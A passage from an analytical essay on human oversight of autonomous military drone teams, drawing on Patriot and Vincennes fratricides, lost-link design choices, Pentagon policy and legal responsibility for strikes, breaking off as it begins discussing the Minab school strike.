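Adding a person does not always improve a decision. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the person and increase it where the person was better. This is a reason for the port's operator to spend the 30 seconds checking whether the police have a helicopter in the air or a survey firm has a permit,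 rather than checking the shape of a wing, which software may recognise better.

### The Tornado

Crews of the Patriot air-defence missile system have faced such decisions in war. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

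In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, having had about a minute to decide.

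The British inquiry found a long chain of faults:

- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the challenge, had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.
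- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The crew had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

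According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves, so people made the decision to fire. They had twice as long to decide as the port's operator would have, but little information that could have contradicted the symbol on the screen. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But because the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, delay would have looked like the most dangerous choice.

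### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. It could then pick a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Because the launchers had been on standby, the order to ready them was in effect also an approval to fire, which the director had either forgotten or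 never known.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts therefore disagree about whether anybody meant to fire. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

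A detail in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, may partly reconcile them. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. Two batteries that made the same report might therefore have been affected by the same error, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared. The port's commander should be similarly wary if two drones with the same software both label an aircraft hostile.

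The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this put Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that.

### Who should have caught the errors?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and when almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can be too high. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones,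 so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley questions how much a person can do in that role, because the job is mostly monitoring, which people do badly. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require. He reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's labels but did not lengthen training much, and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

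Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. The faults in identifying friendly aircraft had shown up in exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. The manufacturer tested the system with operators only at the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Ding and Hawley agree on much of this, and the Tornado case supports them both. Better training might have made the crew hesitate, but it could not have narrowed the criteria the software used to identify a missile.

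Ding's other example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. Ding points instead to the display, which made the information hard to use. An engineer at the manufacturer had fought for an indicator of climb or descent, but the display had none, so the crew had to compare altitudes in their heads or on paper. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

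Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. If so, sailors who asked about the old number got the altitude of a plane that really was descending. This account is uncertain, but the same mix-up could happen at the port, where approvals identify targets by track number. If the software reassigns a number, it should alert the operator and cancel any approval tied to that number.

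Even after a mistaken shot, a crew can be slow to react. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement (*Five minutes of chaos*, Marine Corps Times, 2025). That would be long enough for a whole attack at the port. Investigators also blamed rushed training and failed equipment, according to the Air Force Times version of the article (2025).

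### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

People can also rush a decision when no attacker is on the way. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported on Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said the army knew that about 10 percent of the program's suggestions were wrong.

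The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the conditions in international law and the military's own rules. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote, citing a later Washington Post investigation, that the reports of approvals within seconds were likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They do not say how long reviews took, and the public evidence does not settle the matter.

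If the reports are right, the hurry had a different cause from the hurry at the port. One officer described approving dozens of targets a day. Sixty approvals at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so an officer could have spent several times as long on each one. The suspects were often at home, and nothing as urgent as an incoming missile forced a decision within 20 seconds. The checks would then have been short because of orders or pressure to produce targets. If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, commanders made the main judgment earlier, when they decided how much doubt to accept, and a longer look at each name might have changed little.

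### Giving the operator more time

The queue model can give a rough comparison of some remedies. Each row below changes one thing about the port's twelve drones.

| Change | Average time to an answer | Answers that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 61% |
| Half as many requests | 24 seconds | 29% |
| Strikes first, if one request in ten is a strike | 16 seconds for strikes | 16% of strikes |
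| A second operator who shares the queue | 17 seconds | 18% |
| Detection at 5 km instead of 3 km | 60 seconds | 31% |

The commander can reduce requests by letting drones settle harmless matters, such as swapping sectors, among themselves. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop on civil drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) imagine one person supervising fifty delivery drones and stepping in only when something new happens. If each request took 15 seconds, that person would be as busy as the port's operator when each drone asked about once every 17 minutes. Butler and colleagues also warn that a bad design can flood people with alerts or leave them with no meaningful part in the work. An operator who hears from the drones once an hour may answer promptly but is more likely to have stopped paying attention.

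Ranking requests by urgency makes routine ones wait only about 5 seconds longer on average. The figure for strikes assumes that the operator drops routine work at once, and one who finishes the current task first would take about 27 seconds on average. Ranking also relies on the software to identify what is urgent, and software that misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile would have put it at the top of the list.

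A second operator helps most if both can take the next request from the whole team. If each handled six drones separately, they would still be late 29 percent of the time, because one might be idle while the other had a queue. Butler and colleagues expect civil fleets to move towards sharing requests between operators, but they warn that delayed messages could produce conflicting commands. The 18 percent figure is a best case because it leaves out the time the operators spend talking to each other, which one of the two people at Fort Campbell found a burden.

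An operator can start some decisions before they become urgent. A radar that reaches 5 kilometres gives the operator 70 seconds instead of 30, and a planner who lists the day's survey flights in advance saves the operator a phone call. Approving a formation as a group also saves time, because the operator makes one decision instead of thirty.

The commander can't slow an attacker down, but slowing the port's own drones gives the operator fewer finds to judge per hour. This suits missions in which the drones choose when to attack. A bomber drone that has found a parked truck can circle while somebody studies the video, though circling drains its battery and makes it more likely to be shot down. If waiting would lose only a little time, there is no good reason to give the operator a 30-second limit.

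### Automatic defence within narrow limits

None of these changes would let a person judge thirty fast drones one by one. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts automatic fire against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to check each one would be overwhelmed. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly could be in the way. The Army then used similar logic in crowded airspace, where aircraft and missiles are much easier to confuse.

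The port's situation is closer to Patriot's than to Safeguard's, and friendly aircraft may still be flying during a mass attack. On the night of 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM was still investigating the cause when it announced the loss, so the incident is not evidence against automatic fire in particular.

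The port's commander could reasonably allow automatic strikes over the outer anchorage during an attack, with the same kinds of limits as a zone approval, once police and rescue helicopters have orders to stay away. Every console should show in large letters that the team is in automatic mode, and an order to get ready should never be able to start an attack, as one did in 2003. Someone should also watch with a stop button, but the evidence on vigilance and slow recovery suggests that this person will often be too late. The limits on area, time and number of strikes therefore have to be tight enough to keep the damage tolerable even if nobody presses the button.

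## What may the drones do when the link to the operator fails?

A stop button works only while the drones can receive its signal, so the port's commander has to decide before the watch what each drone will do if it loses the signal and which permissions it will keep.

### Why losing contact is normal

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. A jammer drowns it out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. If the operator's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful and have similar antennas, the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

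(distance to the operator / distance to the jammer)²

A port drone that is 3 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer on a boat receives nine times as much noise as signal. Radios that hop between frequencies can cope with some noise, but an attacking drone must approach the enemy, and the ratio of noise to signal worsens as it does. Hills and buildings also block signals, so a drone diving at a target on the ground may lose its line of sight to the operator's antenna in the last few seconds, even if nobody is jamming.

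The link carries orders to the drone and video back to the operator, and one direction can fail while the other still works. An operator who still had video but couldn't send orders might watch drone 7 follow a police helicopter. That operator would be on the loop only in name, because they could neither correct the drone nor stop it.

The drone has to infer from missing signals that the link has failed. If the console sends a short signal every second and the drone treats the link as lost after five misses, a drone moving at 20 metres per second flies 100 metres before it reacts. A shorter wait would set off the lost-link routine whenever a drone passed behind a crane.

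### Return, wait, search or strike

| Behaviour | When it suits | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Routine patrols with a clear way home | The guarded area empties, and an enemy can follow the drone to its launch site |
| Wait in place | Short gaps, such as a pass behind a crane | The jamming outlasts the battery |
| Continue searching | Tasks that involve no force | Nobody can correct a mistake |
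| Finish an approved strike | The last seconds of an attack on a target the operator chose | An order to call it off can't get through |
| Act on a standing permission | A mass attack under jamming | The scene changes after the commander gave the permission |

A commander can combine these responses. A port drone might hover for 20 seconds, go back to the last place where it had a signal, and fly home if it still can't connect. But if all twelve drones did this, an attacker with one jammer could clear the harbour of drones, so the commander would probably keep some of them searching. Finding the way home is also harder when the enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the radio.

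A drone that continues searching can at least keep a record for the operator. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes a drone that logs every detection on board. It shares the log with the ground and other drones while it has a link, and stores it to share later when range, terrain or jamming cuts the link. The operator might then learn about the police helicopter twenty minutes after the drone detects it.

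Whether a drone should finish an approved strike is harder to decide, because without a link it can't check whether the operator has revoked the approval. One compromise is to let the drone finish only if it heard from the console within the last five seconds. The operator could still have changed their mind in that time, but the facts would have had little time to change.

### What companies have shown and what forces use

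Onboard final guidance, which lets a drone finish an approved strike, is already in wide use in Ukraine. The operator picks a target while the link works, then the software locks on and steers the last stretch by itself. According to Meduza's summary of New York Times reporting (*NYT*, 2026), this has until now been the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war.

Companies have demonstrated the same division of work with several drones. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that one operator in Florida directed three armed drones at three separate targets on 13 January 2026. Auterion, whose software flew the drones, says the operator authorised the use of lethal force while the software handled navigation, formation and final guidance.

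A Swedish test at Karlskoga in the same month left more to the software. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that people set the limits and pressed a button to start the mission. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. People therefore still decided where the drone could work.

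The test did not show what happens when a link fails. According to InternetUA, a pilot stood by and the connection stayed up throughout. Scaleout, which supplied the software, describes a mission with "no operator in the loop, no network connection". Both accounts can be true if the drone had a link but did not use it. The accounts also differ on the aircraft (an Airolit S1 in Scaleout's account, BAE Systems' ALMA in the press) and on the type of vehicle it attacked. BAE's press release about the event did not mention a strike.

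Scaleout's design could lead a drone to attack something other than the particular target a commander had approved. The software keeps re-ranking everything it detects, so it can switch to a more valuable target in mid-mission. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the chase once the software recognises the target with enough confidence. Scaleout does not explain how the drone would distinguish the original vehicle from another of the same type. For an approved strike, engineers would have to turn off the re-ranking and make the drone give up soon after losing its target.

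Other companies try to keep the link working. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) describes a trial in Oklahoma in which a long-endurance drone from the American company Shield AI flew high to relay signals between the ground station and fast Hornet strike drones. The company claims that the relay could pass on new tasks even when jamming blocked the direct signal. A relay can also carry stop orders, so it may preserve some human control. But the software also reassigned targets between the drones in flight without human intervention. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* covers a related trial in Segovia, which the company presented as preparation for places where command links are "degraded or denied". None of these accounts measures how often orders got through real jamming.

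Combat experience is more relevant, though much of the evidence about it also comes from companies. Fink and Westlake, who help develop Swarmer's software, write that it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, many of them under jamming. They do not state how often the link failed during an attack, or what the drones did when it failed.

Some Russian drones have no link to an operator. Ukrainian investigators who examined Molniya drones that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, according to Meduza. They believe an operator programmes in a location, such as a petrol station, and the software picks the final target there, such as a propane tank. On 6 July 2026, one of these drones hit a wall on its way to a petrol station, and its wreckage killed three civilians, as described in Tu.no's *Russland tester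 fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

This evidence is stronger than a company's announcement, because reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and investigators could read the unencrypted data. But it comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. According to a former defence minister, Ukraine is also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

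### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The Department of Defense dropped this provision in 2023, so the current directive has no separate lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons.

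The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result because it contains no exception for a lost link. If engineers designed the port's drones to choose new targets after losing the link, the drones would have an autonomous mode and might need senior review.

The general rule on time and area applies to strikes already under way. A drone may finish an approved strike if it can do so within those limits. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", and without a link it can only terminate.

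Drones that defend a base by choosing their own targets are exempt from senior review only if an operator can end an attack even after a weapon failure, and the Pentagon counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a literal reading, a team that keeps choosing targets under jamming is no longer operator-supervised and loses the exemption. A Pentagon lawyer could answer that the definition of "operator-supervised" concerns how engineers design the weapon, not whether the radio works at a given moment. The safest way to satisfy both readings is to have the drones stop choosing targets when the link fails.

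Changing a lost-link setting may also require new tests. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the Pentagon's test director can require further tests of each new or revised "operating state". A switch from "return to base" to "act on a standing permission" would probably count as a new or revised state.

### Four limits on a standing permission

A standing permission needs the same details as an ordinary approval, including limits on the time, the area, the number of strikes and the class of target. But the drone has to enforce them without being able to consult anyone.

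A time limit on the permission is the easiest limit to check, because a drone's clock works without a link. Engineers can also make the permission expire unless the console renews it every few seconds, but an enemy can then disarm the whole team by jamming the link. If the drones are instead allowed to strike when the link is jammed, an enemy could jam it and lure them into attacking the wrong aircraft.

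To check the area, a drone must know its own position and the target's. When it loses satellite navigation, it can estimate its own position from its movements, but the errors add up. If the error is 2 percent of the distance flown, the drone could be 100 metres off after 5 kilometres, so it should refuse to strike anything within 100 metres of the boundary. Scaleout reports that its drone located targets to within one or two metres by averaging many estimates, but the company lists GPS drift among the sources of error, so that accuracy may not hold under jamming.

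Each drone can count its own strikes but not necessarily the team's. Suppose the commander allows six strikes and the twelve drones, each with one weapon, lose contact with one another. Each drone may then count the whole allowance as unused, and the team could make twelve strikes. The commander can prevent this by authorising six of the drones to make one strike each before the watch begins.

The class of target is the least reliable limit, because the drone depends on its recognition software to identify targets. A commander can narrow the class by speed and height, which the drone measures, but an innocent aircraft can match those too.

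A drone can generally check whether a measurement falls within a limit, but it needs a person to find out whether the police have launched their own drone, or to decide whether a strike is still worth the harm it may cause.

### A fishing boat enters the anchorage

Suppose the harbour is closed at two in the morning, and the commander expects an attack under jamming. The commander authorises the drones to make up to six strikes on small quadcopters over the outer anchorage in the next ten minutes without asking again. The commander accepts this because the anchorage is empty and any wreckage will fall into the water.

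The link drops at 2:03. Two minutes later, a fishing boat whose crew missed the closure notice sails into the anchorage. The operator sees it on the harbour radar but can't warn the drones. A quadcopter over the boat would still be within all four limits, but the reason for the permission no longer holds, because wreckage could now hit the crew. The permission should therefore include a fifth condition, that it lapses if any vessel enters the area.

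Drone 5's camera detects the boat, so drone 5 gives up its permission and alerts the drones nearby. Their radios may still reach one another when they can't reach the shore, because the distances are shorter. Drone 9, on the far side of the anchorage, doesn't receive the alert and hasn't seen the boat. To cover this case, the commander could require each drone to check the water below the target for vessels just before it strikes. A camera can still miss a small boat without lights, and then only the permission's expiry at 2:10 protects the crew.

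The permission should stay lapsed until a person renews it. If the boat disappears from drone 5's video, it may have left the anchorage or moved out of the camera's view. In the meantime, the drones can keep following intruders and recording what they find.

### Does a decision made before launch count as control?

Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about whether a drone may attack without a link to its operator. Neither British nor American policy rules it out. Supporters can point out that a gunner can't call back a shell either, and that Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, attacks radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. In their view, a commander who understands the weapon, the area and the enemy controls the strike by planning it.

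Critics reply that a shell lands where the gunner aimed it, usually within a minute or two, while a searching drone may attack something the commander never knew about. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states limit the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous attacks, and that people be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off. The port's standing permission could set those limits, but without a link nobody could supervise or stop the drones. The law of war also requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If the link is down, the drone's camera may be the only means of detecting the mistake.

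The comparison with a shell is fair when a drone finishes a strike that an operator approved five seconds earlier. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for an hour. The important difference is how much can change between the decision and the strike, and for some changes a commander can estimate this beforehand. If boats enter the anchorage at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is

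1 − e^(−*λt*)

On a closed night with one boat every five hours, the chance of at least one boat arriving within ten minutes is about 3 percent. On an afternoon with six boats an hour, it is 63 percent. A commander who accepts a 5 percent chance could let the permission last about 15 minutes at night but only 31 seconds in the afternoon. The estimate covers only boats, and past traffic does not help predict a ceasefire or a rescue flight.

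## Who answers for harm done by a drone team?

A commander who accepts a 5 percent chance that a boat will enter the anchorage has to expect that one eventually will. If a strike then kills somebody on board, investigators must trace the death back to the decisions that led to it. One person gave the permission, another may have chosen the size of the team, and engineers trained the software. The law has separate tests for the operator, the commander and the state, so the government might owe compensation even if a court convicts nobody.

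### The operator's own liability

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. Under the manual's July 2023 revision, attackers must presume that a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. For example, an operator with 30 seconds to decide can look at the video and a list of permits, but can't wait for a survey firm to return a call.

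Breaking this duty is not automatically a war crime. Under Articles 8 and 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors normally have to prove that the accused intended to attack civilians or civilian property. An operator who sincerely believes that a surveyor's quadcopter is carrying a bomb lacks that intent, even if the belief is careless. However, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003. By that standard, an operator who approves every request while knowing that many labels are wrong might be guilty.

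Under American military law, a court-martial can also convict someone for carelessness, either as negligent dereliction of duty (Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice) or as killing through culpable negligence (Article 119). But a deadly mistake may not lead to a trial. After a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, the military disciplined 16 people administratively but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

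### The commander's orders and omissions

Commanders answer for their own orders. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who orders a crime is as liable as one who commits it, so a commander who knowingly sends drones against civilians is liable even if software located the civilians.

Meduza reported that a Russian drone with no operator link killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, one of them a 19-year-old student. Whoever programmed it to fly to a petrol station chose the place but not the victims. If they knew that the station served only civilians, the target was unlawful whatever the software did in the last few seconds. If they believed the station supplied the army, a prosecutor would have a much harder case.

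Command responsibility covers commanders who gave no criminal order but let their subordinates commit crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute mainly requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or report them for investigation. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I is somewhat narrower because the commander must at least have had information that pointed to the crime.

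*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure responsibility because the machine, its developers and its operators share the decision, and no single one of them can definitively answer for it. Several people can be liable for one death, though, so the main obstacle is that command responsibility depends on somebody else's crime. A drone can't commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake hasn't either. The doctrine would apply to a port commander who ignored logs showing that an operator knowingly approved strikes on journalists' drones, but not to a commander whose software malfunctioned.

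### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Under the general rule, which the UN's International Law Commission restated in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. A soldier's act is attributable to the state even if the soldier exceeded orders. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks an obligation.

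It can be hard for victims to win compensation from a state in court. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, some of the victims' families sued the US government and the companies that had built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, without ruling on who was at fault, because American law bars claims that arise from combat. Four years later, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without accepting liability.

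### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argues that sufficiently autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

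1. It is ethical to use a weapon only if people can normally hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because orders influence such a weapon but do not determine what it does.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and therefore nobody can punish it.
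5. No other candidate is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the dead, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also points out that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. He supports the third premise by comparing these weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame.

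The third premise is the most disputed. A commander who can't control a drone's particular choice can still control whether to release it, where, for how long and against what. People are often blamed, in law and in ordinary morality, for running an unreasonable risk, even when they did not choose the result. Sparrow accepts blaming the commander for weapons that are merely unpredictable, which he likens to long-range artillery, but thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. Today's drones seem much closer to artillery. People trained the Zaporizhzhia drone to recognise certain kinds of target, and it had no goals of its own that it could revise.

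A commander might also take every reasonable precaution and still kill the wrong person. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in any war are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often drones cause harm without anybody's negligence. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap in responsibility to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not to the technology. Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance. This would guarantee that somebody answers for the harm, but punishing that officer for a blameless accident is the unfairness that worries Sparrow.

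Making the state pay avoids that unfairness. In 2016 Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would compensate victims of autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, likewise wants rules that reach beyond individual intent. A state can't be imprisoned, but it can compensate the relatives and explain what happened, which satisfies much of Sparrow's first premise. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reject that premise as the main test. They think a weapon should be judged mainly by whether it redistributes risk fairly, so a drone could be permissible if it endangered civilians less than a human crew would, even when nobody could be blamed for some of its errors.

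### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves little of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room did not directly display the water level in the critical tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but they shut off the pumps because they had the wrong information.

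In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot returned control to a startled crew. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, and by that definition only the pilots could have failed. Similarly, if a port console met its specification by giving the operator 30 seconds for each request, only the operator could have failed, even if five requests arrived together.

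The people near the machine do not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By then, nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that people near the machine are most exposed to blame just after a well-publicised accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief quickly suggested that the company was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

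Elish studied public blame, not legal liability, and a few chosen cases can't show how common the problem is. Militaries sometimes protect their operators, as when Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had not been negligent. Organisations can still benefit from having a person involved. Wilson and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green's warning that requirements for human oversight let agencies adopt flawed software and "shirk accountability" for the harm. They also describe a European liability proposal, since withdrawn. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to add a nominal human to the loop.

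### A surveyor's drone in the queue

Suppose the port is an American base in a country at war. Five requests are waiting when drone 9 sends a request to strike track 64, a quadcopter 25 seconds from a tanker. The screen shows an object slung underneath and the label "hostile, 96 percent". The operator looks at the screen for six seconds and approves. The quadcopter belongs to a survey firm, the object is a laser scanner, and the wreckage kills a surveyor in a boat below. The firm's permit was on the planner's list, which the operator could have opened with one click but did not.

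The operator had authority over strikes on uncrewed aircraft above open water and believed this one was hostile, so a war-crimes charge would probably fail. A charge of dereliction would depend on whether a careful operator in the same position would have checked the list. A careful operator probably would have if this were the only request on the screen, but that is much less clear if five more were waiting, each with its own deadline. The developer might reasonably say that this was one of the four errors expected in every hundred labels shown at 96 percent confidence.

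Changing one fact moves much of the responsibility elsewhere.

| Changed fact | Who then answers for more | What could shift it again |
|---|---|---|
| The console hid a warning that radar and camera disagreed | The developer, and the officials who accepted the display | The operator had switched such warnings off |
| Trials had shown that most answers came too late with twelve drones, and the commander kept twelve | The commander | Headquarters had refused to send a second operator |
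| Labels shown at 96 percent were right only 70 percent of the time | The developer, if proper testing would have revealed it | The commander had seen the errors in the logs and done nothing |

The operator could not reasonably have found the hidden warning in time, so it matters little that the information was somewhere in the system. Sparrow foresaw a version of this problem when he asked whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for a decision based on a computer's wrong label of friend or foe. He concluded that a human approving a decision does not settle who is responsible for the information behind it.

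The commander who kept twelve drones is not liable through command responsibility, because the operator committed no crime. The better argument is that the commander neglected their own duty by planning a watch on which nobody could verify targets properly. The commander could answer that six drones would have left the harbour mouth unguarded. That defence is stronger if they asked for help and recorded the refusal, and more of the responsibility then shifts to headquarters and the state.

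If the software overstated its confidence, a hundred strikes approved at "96 percent" would hit about 30 harmless aircraft instead of four. An operator could not detect this from a single request. The surveyor's family might sue the developer, but American law gives military suppliers a defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A developer that concealed poor test results would lose this defence. Even then, the rule on combat claims that ended the *Vincennes* suit might block the case.

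The state remains answerable in every version, because its own forces made the strike. Buying the software from a company does not change that.

### The Minab school inquiry

The most important recent inquiry concerns a missile strike, not a drone team. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children.

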